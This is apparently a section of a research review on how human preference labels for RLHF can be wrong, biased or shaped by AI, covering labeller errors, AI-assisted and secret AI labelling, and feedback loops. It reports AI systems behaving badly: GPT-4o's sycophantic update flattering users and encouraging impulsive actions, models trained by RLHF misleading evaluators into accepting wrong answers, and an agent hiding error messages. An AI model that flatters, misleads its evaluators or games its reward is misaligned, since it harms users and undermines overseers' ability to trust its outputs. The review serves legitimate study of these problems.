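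They prove that at least one of the two problems must occur if each sequence of events always produces the same observation and a policy that only looks best is compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The theorem does not give the size of the loss. The labeller in the model is also unrealistically good, since she knows exactly what she values, is perfectly consistent apart from the Bradley-Terry randomness, and can be wrong only about the events she can't see.

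Even a developer who knew those beliefs exactly could only sometimes recover the labeller's true values. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same to the labeller whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much she minds the suppression when the installation works.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a related effect with real people. In the question-answering part of the study, 35 evaluators judged whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, they approved more of its answers and made more mistakes, although the answers were correct no more often than before.

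### Hurried, careless and hostile labelling

Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check each pair of answers for errors. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical worker finished a pair in under three minutes. In that time, the worker had to read the prompt and both answers, check for several kinds of error and, in principle, look up the facts.

These workers correctly rated the mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't ignoring the task. But a worker can notice that an answer is about the wrong subject and still not check a date. Time pressure can therefore make people rely on whatever they can judge quickly, such as tone, length and layout, which leads to errors in the same direction rather than random ones. Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time available, so their study did not test this explanation.

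Truly random choices do less damage than systematic errors. If 75% of careful labellers prefer answer A, the reward gap between A and the other answer should be 1.10. If one labeller in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. The reward model becomes less sensitive to quality but still ranks the answers correctly.

Deliberately picking the worse answer does more damage than choosing at random because it shifts the labels towards that answer. The contractor who told Cox about both practices had worked on models for various AI companies, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. That is probably right if everyone does an equal share of the work. With one saboteur among 300 labellers, A's share falls from 75% to about 74.8%. If a tenth of labellers always pick the worse answer, it falls to 67.5% and the gap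 to 0.73. Saboteurs would have to make up a third of the workforce to erase the preference.

But labellers don't always do equal amounts of work. In a small group like the one that supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons, one hostile worker could have a large effect, especially on specialised topics that few others label. Cox's contractor is a single anonymous source describing their own conduct, so the account shows that deliberate bad labelling happens but not how common it is.

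### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

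Within a week, OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Unlike paid labellers, who compare answers, these users rate a single reply addressed to them, and they may enjoy being flattered.

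OpenAI's tests before release gave mixed warnings:

- **Offline tests**, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style.

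OpenAI released the update because it had done well in a user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because a model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers had improved.

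OpenAI knows directly what it changed, how the tests came out and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. Its "early assessment" is that changes which had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also says that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

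The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can please users in tests and still behave badly. It is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings were the main cause, although that explanation fits the studies of preference data.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user metrics look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

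### Why agreement does not rule out a shared error

Developers often judge labels by inter-labeller agreement, which is how often different people give the same label to the same item. These are figures for some well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Labeller and researcher | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
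| Anthropic's comparisons | Worker and researcher | about 63% |
| Anthropic's data, judged again by students | Two students, with ties allowed | 59% |
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs without disagreement among three to five labellers | 76% |
| MultiPref | Pairs without disagreement among four labellers | 61% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, while four people would all agree only one time in eight. Allowing ties also creates more ways to disagree, and the last two rows leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

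Agreement between annotators also depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers describe agreement across this range as good, but in their later experiment workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers marked them in 20.3%.

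Labellers can agree closely because they all miss the same errors. Suppose 25 answers in 100 contain an error, and each labeller independently notices 9% of the errors and never flags a correct answer. Two labellers will agree on all 75 correct answers. They will also agree on about 84% of the other 25, nearly always because both missed the error. Overall, they agree on about 96% of the answers even though each misses 91% of the errors.

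Now suppose the developer trains them until each notices half of the errors. Their agreement falls to 87.5%, because one now often notices an error that the other misses. A developer who selected labellers for high agreement would prefer the pair as they were before this training.

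## Labels made with AI help

An AI assistant can point out an error that every labeller has missed or lead them all into one that none would have made alone, depending partly on what it gives them.

In the earlier question about which planet has the most moons, one answer confidently says Jupiter and the other says probably Saturn. An AI assistant can give the labeller evidence, such as a recent count of each planet's moons or a critique of the Jupiter answer as possibly out of date. It can also suggest a verdict by marking the Saturn answer as better. A labeller can also secretly let a chatbot choose between the answers.

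When an AI gives labellers evidence, they can make a better-informed judgment and the choice remains theirs, although a one-sided selection of evidence can steer them. When the AI suggests a verdict, it makes it easy for labellers to stop judging for themselves. If labellers secretly let the AI choose the label, the developer unknowingly collects labels that involve no human judgment.

### Critiques and evidence

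The idea of having a language model criticise its own output goes back at least to Saunders and colleagues (2022). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, the name for models that OpenAI trained to critique code. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with errors that a language model had made naturally, their critiques won 63% of comparisons with critiques written by people. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

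The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A labeller who believes such a report may reject working code they would otherwise have accepted. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false reports.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI system's output help people most. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, its verdicts matched those of high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for ordinary crowdworkers working alone.

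The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only about 60% of the time, and crowdworkers did better. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdicts on the other sentences and gave these 280 to people. Nine separate groups each received a different form of help.

Search results with selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy on the hard sentences. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people.

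People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the losses offset the gains. The interface had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, at least one would still look that good by chance about a fifth of the time. A larger follow-up also favoured evidence. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority votes of people who saw evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people worked unaided. But the follow-up took place later and was open to people who had already done the task, so practice may explain part of the difference.

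By a third round, the crowdworkers had improved, and unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new labellers could therefore keep using it after it has started to make their labels less accurate.

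People who question a chatbot get evidence and verdicts mixed together. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers knew that the chatbot got exactly three of each person's four questions right when asked directly. People first answered alone, then questioned the chatbot and could change their answers.

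With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting its direct answers would have scored 75%. The help therefore raises accuracy by 16 percentage points for a developer who would otherwise have used unaided labels, but lowers it by four for one who could have used the chatbot's answers.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer than the other participants did. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on questions the chatbot had got wrong, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

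People sometimes caught the chatbot's mistakes. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the chatbot had earlier chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what it told them. But looking for evidence doesn't always reveal an error. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

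A shared critique can also bring people's ratings closer together. In a very small test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't show that the critique caused the agreement, and they don't show which ratings were better.

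### Suggested and pre-filled labels

Two larger experiments tested how people respond to suggested verdicts. Both studied annotation in general rather than comparisons between two chatbot answers, so they don't measure the effect on preference labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 quotations from people in New York talking about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. For each quotation, five crowdworkers chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

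One group worked without suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw them under "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the crowdworkers had also chosen:

| People out of five who had to choose a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
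|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. All five people accepted GPT-4's labels most often (38% of the time) when the labels were pre-filled. Overlap still rose a lot when people were told that the suggestions came from AI.

People took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on a quotation instead of 54, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

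These labels have no independent right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made them worse. Someone working through 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. But suggestions can also change what a dataset appears to show. Groups applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotations without help and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions.

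The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both tests. A developer who tests a reward model on AI-assisted preference labels could overrate it in the same way, especially if the reward model and the assistant have similar biases.

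The effect on preference labels could well be smaller. With only two answers, a labeller would agree with the AI half the time by chance, so agreement has less room to rise. The labeller is also less likely to overlook an option. But when both answers seem about equally good, it is easy to pick the one the AI highlighted.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied who corrects bad AI suggestions, using a task with objectively correct answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong on purpose. They included only the last seven tables in their results, four of which came with a wrong figure.

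People caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could not be spotted without understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Human review may therefore remove the obvious errors from a set of suggestions and leave the subtle ones, which then carry a reviewer's approval.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct suggestions. Crowdworkers who had not taken the survey, and who probably resemble an ordinary labelling workforce, performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

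The test gave sceptics an unusual advantage, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have earned a score of 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. If nine in ten suggestions were right, sceptics' needless corrections could outweigh the errors they caught. Beck and colleagues also had no group working without suggestions, so their results don't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

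The researchers asked half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They were still slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. A labelling tool that requires a written reason only for overruling the AI would create the same incentive to agree.

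Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor three wrong suggestions at the start made much difference. Simple fixes such as higher pay or an early warning may therefore not be enough to make people check suggestions properly.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Copied mistakes are hard to detect from agreement figures. In this made-up example, labellers choose between two answers, one of which is right. On a hard subset of prompts, each labeller working alone is right 70% of the time, while the AI is right only 40% of the time. The errors labellers make when working alone are independent of one another and of the AI's. Each labeller independently copies the AI 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone.

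A labeller's accuracy falls from 70% to 52%:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52

Two labellers working alone agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. When they have the AI's verdict, there are three cases:

- **Both copy it**, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They always agree.
- **Neither copies it**, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They agree 58% of the time, as before.
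- **Only one copies it**, with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. They agree when the AI and the other labeller are both right or both wrong, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

Overall agreement therefore rises from 58% to 67%:

0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.46 ≈ 0.67

Majority voting makes the damage worse. If five labellers work alone, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

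10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Once they can copy the AI, the result depends on whether it is right. If it is, each labeller is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and putting 0.88 in place of 0.7 in the same calculation gives a correct majority 98.6% of the time. If the AI is wrong, a labeller can be right only by judging alone, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the majority is right just 13.8% of the time. The AI is right on 40% of the prompts, so the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 48%:

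0.4 × 0.986 + 0.6 × 0.138 ≈ 0.48

Hiring more labellers would not fix this. The majority of a very large group would almost always match the AI, so the majority's accuracy would fall towards 40%, whereas without the AI it would rise towards 100%.

The same copying improves the labels if the AI is accurate enough. If the AI is right 90% of the time and nothing else changes, each labeller's accuracy becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82.

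| | No AI help | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller's accuracy | 70% | 52% | 82% |
| Agreement between two labellers | 58% | 67% | 77% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 48% | 90% |

Agreement rises in both cases, so it can't tell the developer whether the help is working.

An AI that is more accurate than each labeller can still make a group less accurate, because the labellers become less independent and so less able to correct one another. In this example, individual labels improve if the AI is right more than 70% of the time, but the majority vote of five labellers improves only if it is right more than about 82% of the time. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, each labeller's accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, while the majority's falls from 84% to 77%.

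Real labellers tend to share some errors even without AI help, so they have less independence to lose when they get it. If the unaided crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' first round had made independent errors, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, based on about five or six ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time, so the crowdworkers were evidently making some of the same mistakes. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time in that setting, more often than either the majority vote or the individual crowdworker. Copying it often would probably have improved the labels there, but copying would have made them worse on the 280 hard sentences.

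### What Skywork's labellers could use

Liu and colleagues openly gave AI help to the people labelling data for Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that did well on several benchmarks. Labellers could use search engines, specialised models for mathematics or code, and leading chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They had to check facts with a search engine and ask a language model to run any code. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a language model, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

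Before the labeller opened a pair of answers, language models had classified the task, assessed how objective and controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a good answer should have, and written a guideline for that pair. Labellers checked and edited this material.

For many pairs classed as objective, a language model had also marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The labeller then read the answers "in general" and no longer had to question a chatbot about them, which saved a lot of time. Liu and colleagues still call the result human annotation, but the model's mark is a suggested verdict and carries the same risk of copying as GPT-4's pre-filled labels.

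Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that rate they would have made roughly 100,000 labels, while the final reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. Language models used the human labels as examples when labelling other pairs, and a reward model trained on the human labels helped filter the rest. An error that labellers had copied from a chatbot could therefore spread to many pairs that no person saw.

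Liu and colleagues tested how much the help improved the reward model. The same labellers curated three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The researchers added each set to the starting data and trained a reward model on the result.

| What labellers had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
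| Also the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be noise. But the last group received search engines and chatbots together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The test also covers only the first round of a much longer process. Most of the benchmarks favour verifiably correct answers, and looking things up should help most with those.

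In a further test, the researchers had different methods label the same pairs again and compared the results with the human labels they already had:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

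The original labellers were allowed to use language models, which favours methods that also use them. Some of the extra agreement could come from shared errors. The pattern is still plausible, since combining people with language models added six points on objective pairs and only one on subjective pairs. A chatbot can help someone check a date or a calculation, but it has no special information about which of two jokes that person finds funnier.

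Skywork's researchers noticed that different language models had their own strong biases as labellers. They also say that their detailed guidelines make labels more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences. Skywork's labels are probably better informed than unaided ones, at least on questions of fact, but they are less independent. A high benchmark score does not measure that loss of independence.

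### Secret use of chatbots

OpenAI's contractors work under much stricter rules. According to internal documents that Cox obtained in September 2026, people who check other contractors' work may not use AI in any form, including Grammarly and AI translation. All three contractors he interviewed about these projects said reviewers are told not to use AI. Mercor, which supplied two of these contractors, told him that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

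One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" of the thousands of workers have been caught. Another admitted using it for "a little boost" in work they didn't enjoy, and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work.

According to the documents, checkers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, certain punctuation (such as too many dashes), and work submitted suspiciously fast. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

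Most of these signs depend on written text. They may expose a contractor who submits a chatbot's critique, but a choice between two answers contains no prose to check. A contractor could also copy a chatbot's choice, explain it in their own words and wait a few minutes before submitting it, so these signs may mostly catch careless people.

Cox's report establishes that some contractors secretly used AI and that companies removed people for it, but it doesn't give a rate. His sources are a few anonymous workers. One said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but people post examples that already look suspicious. The number of dismissals wouldn't give the rate either, because it leaves out everyone who wasn't caught and may include people whom checkers wrongly accused. The report also doesn't show any damage to OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia's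 *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* makes this point about model collapse, the decline that can follow from training models on AI-written text.

A developer who provides an AI assistant can choose the model, test its accuracy, hide its verdict and record which labels it influenced. The developer can do none of this when contractors use AI secretly. A contractor may be using an old free chatbot, or the same model whose answers they are supposed to judge. In the second case, the model is trained on its own preferences as if they were human feedback.

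Developers may not be able to detect secret AI use from agreement figures either. On the hard prompts discussed earlier, labellers are right 70% of the time and the AI 40%. If one labeller in five always copies the AI while the others work alone, average accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. Two labellers chosen at random from a large workforce then agree about 56% of the time, down from 58%, because a copier is usually paired with someone who isn't copying. A developer watching for a suspicious rise in agreement would therefore not see one.

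## Long-term influence of AI on the people who judge it

Labellers who work without a chatbot may still apply standards they picked up from using AI systems. OpenAI can dismiss a contractor who pastes two answers into a chatbot, but it can't remove that earlier influence.

Suppose a labeller compares two replies to someone who wants to leave a steady job and open a café. One gives a clear opinion, and the other lists points for and against. The labeller prefers the clear opinion, but an AI assistant marks the list as better and she follows its suggestion. The assistant has changed only one label if she goes back to preferring clear opinions once it is gone. But if she has come to prefer lists even when nobody suggests anything, the assistant has changed her own preferences, which will affect her later labels.

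Carry-over is hard to notice because no AI system is involved in producing the later labels. Researchers can detect it only by measuring people's unaided judgments after contact with AI and comparing them with the same people's earlier judgments, or with those of people who had different contact. Several experiments have done this for perception, stereotypes and political opinions. None involved people who label preference data, so applying their results to reward models is an inference.

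### Judgments made before seeing the AI's answer

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) collected human labels, trained a model on them, and showed the model's answers to new people. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, while a neural network trained on their 5,000 answers did so 65% of the time.

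The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched towards "more sad", its answers had the same 3% bias. When they used random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the labels contain no other pattern, always giving the more common answer matches the most labels.

Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two differed. Their first answers also shifted over time, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before any contact with the network, and 61.4% of the time in the last 50 trials.

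Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw one while believing it was the other.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant trend (average 51.5%) | |

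Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and people's belief that the answers came from AI contributed to the drift. If their judgments had been preference labels, a rise from 50% to 61.4% would have widened the fitted reward gap from zero to about 0.46, twice the gap that longer answers had in the WebGPT data.

The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. While they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. While they worked with one that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were about equally large.

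In a third experiment, the AI system was no longer present when people made their final judgments. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

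Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last. People may also adjust their estimates of dots and faces more readily than their values. A labeller with strong views on honesty, for example, has more basis for resisting an AI system's influence than someone who has just glimpsed twelve faces.

### Opinions on public questions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI writing assistant could change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

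Afterwards, everyone answered a survey without the assistant. Among people who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

Most participants did not notice the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose view it supported said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they had not simply let the assistant write for them.

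At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants what they had believed before the task. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A developer who asks labellers whether their standards have changed could therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

The researchers deliberately used a strongly slanted assistant, and the task took about six minutes, so the study doesn't show what a milder slant would do over months. A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

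Deliberate persuasion has larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

Talking to AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat. Debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised it by 8.3 points, after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

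The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can supply quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. An AI system limited to human speed and message length did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The effects also went beyond survey answers, as AI in another experiment was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

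These systems were instructed to persuade, but a chatbot answering an ordinary question usually isn't. Flattery may change people even without such an instruction. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI system and their preference for it. If labellers were affected in this way, they might rate sycophantic answers more highly.

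Preference labelling differs from all of these experiments. Labellers often compare answers that disagree, which may weaken the influence of either one. But if both answers come from the same model, they may share a slant, which the labeller reads twice even though the label can't record it. After thousands of such pairs, an answer without the slant might start to look odd. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would require following the same labellers for months.

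### When the influence comes from the model in training

Labellers may also be influenced by the model that their labels will train. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured one part of this problem and found that evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training.

In the question-answering test, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right. They could consult the story and saw the model's choice and argument. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not tell evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

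| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

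In the first row, evaluators were right less than half the time after RLHF. They spent about as long on these answers as on those from before RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The models had barely improved at the tasks.

However, other researchers later inspected the study's code and found serious problems with the training. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during RLHF the model received only the first 482, which left out the information needed to answer most of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer matched it. The programming task was less severely affected, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

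The critics repeated the training for one of the three set-ups (second row). They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Its accuracy then rose along with its reward. When they left out part of the text again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

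The original team replied that many training systems cut long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates judgment by people who have no time to check a long source. That may justify a reward model that lacks the story, but no reward can train a model to answer from a passage missing from its input.

The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. The error rates are still a valid measure of how people judged these answers, but they are weak evidence of how properly conducted RLHF affects evaluators.

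Even without these problems, the study would not show a lasting change in the evaluators. Each evaluator saw a question only once, and the researchers did not test whether people who had judged the trained model's answers became worse at judging other answers. Glickman and Sharot did measure carry-over to later judgments, but they did not use preference labels or RLHF.

### How a feedback loop hides the shift

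Developers often repeat the cycle of labelling and training, as Anthropic did roughly every week in its 2022 project. If labellers also learn from the model they are training, their judgments can change along with its behaviour.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A labeller's standard starts at 0 and the model's at 1 on some scale, such as how much an answer should hedge. In each round, the labeller first moves 10% of the way towards the model. The model then trains on the labeller's new judgments and moves 50% of the way towards the labeller:

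labeller = labeller + 0.1 × (model − labeller)

model = model + 0.5 × (labeller − model)

| Completed rounds | Labeller | Model | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.348 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.256 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Limit | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0 |

Each round leaves 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of the previous distance, so the labeller moves a total of 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Because the model and the labeller end in perfect agreement, a developer could easily conclude that the model has learned the labeller's values, even though those values shifted from 0 to about 0.18 during the project.

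The final labels alone can't reveal the shift, because a labeller who had always been at 0.18 would produce the same ones. If all the labellers shift in the same way, their agreement with one another won't reveal it either, and each may give stable answers from then on. Only labels from before the shift, or from people who had no contact with the model, could show the change.

The speed of training also affects where the model and the labeller meet. They would meet at about 0.53 if the model moved only 10% towards the labeller each round, because the labeller would spend longer with a model that had hardly changed, and at 0.10 if the model moved all the way each time.

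The assumption that labellers move 10% of the way is similar to what has been measured on a simple perceptual task. People working with Glickman and Sharot's biased dot algorithm moved about 8% of the way towards it over 30 trials, and about 20% in a longer follow-up experiment. But nobody knows the figure for preference labels, and it could be close to zero. The illustration leaves out everything else that shapes a person's standards, such as friends, books and experience, which might pull them back. New labellers would also slow the drift, unless they had been using similar chatbots.

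### Whose preferences count when they can change

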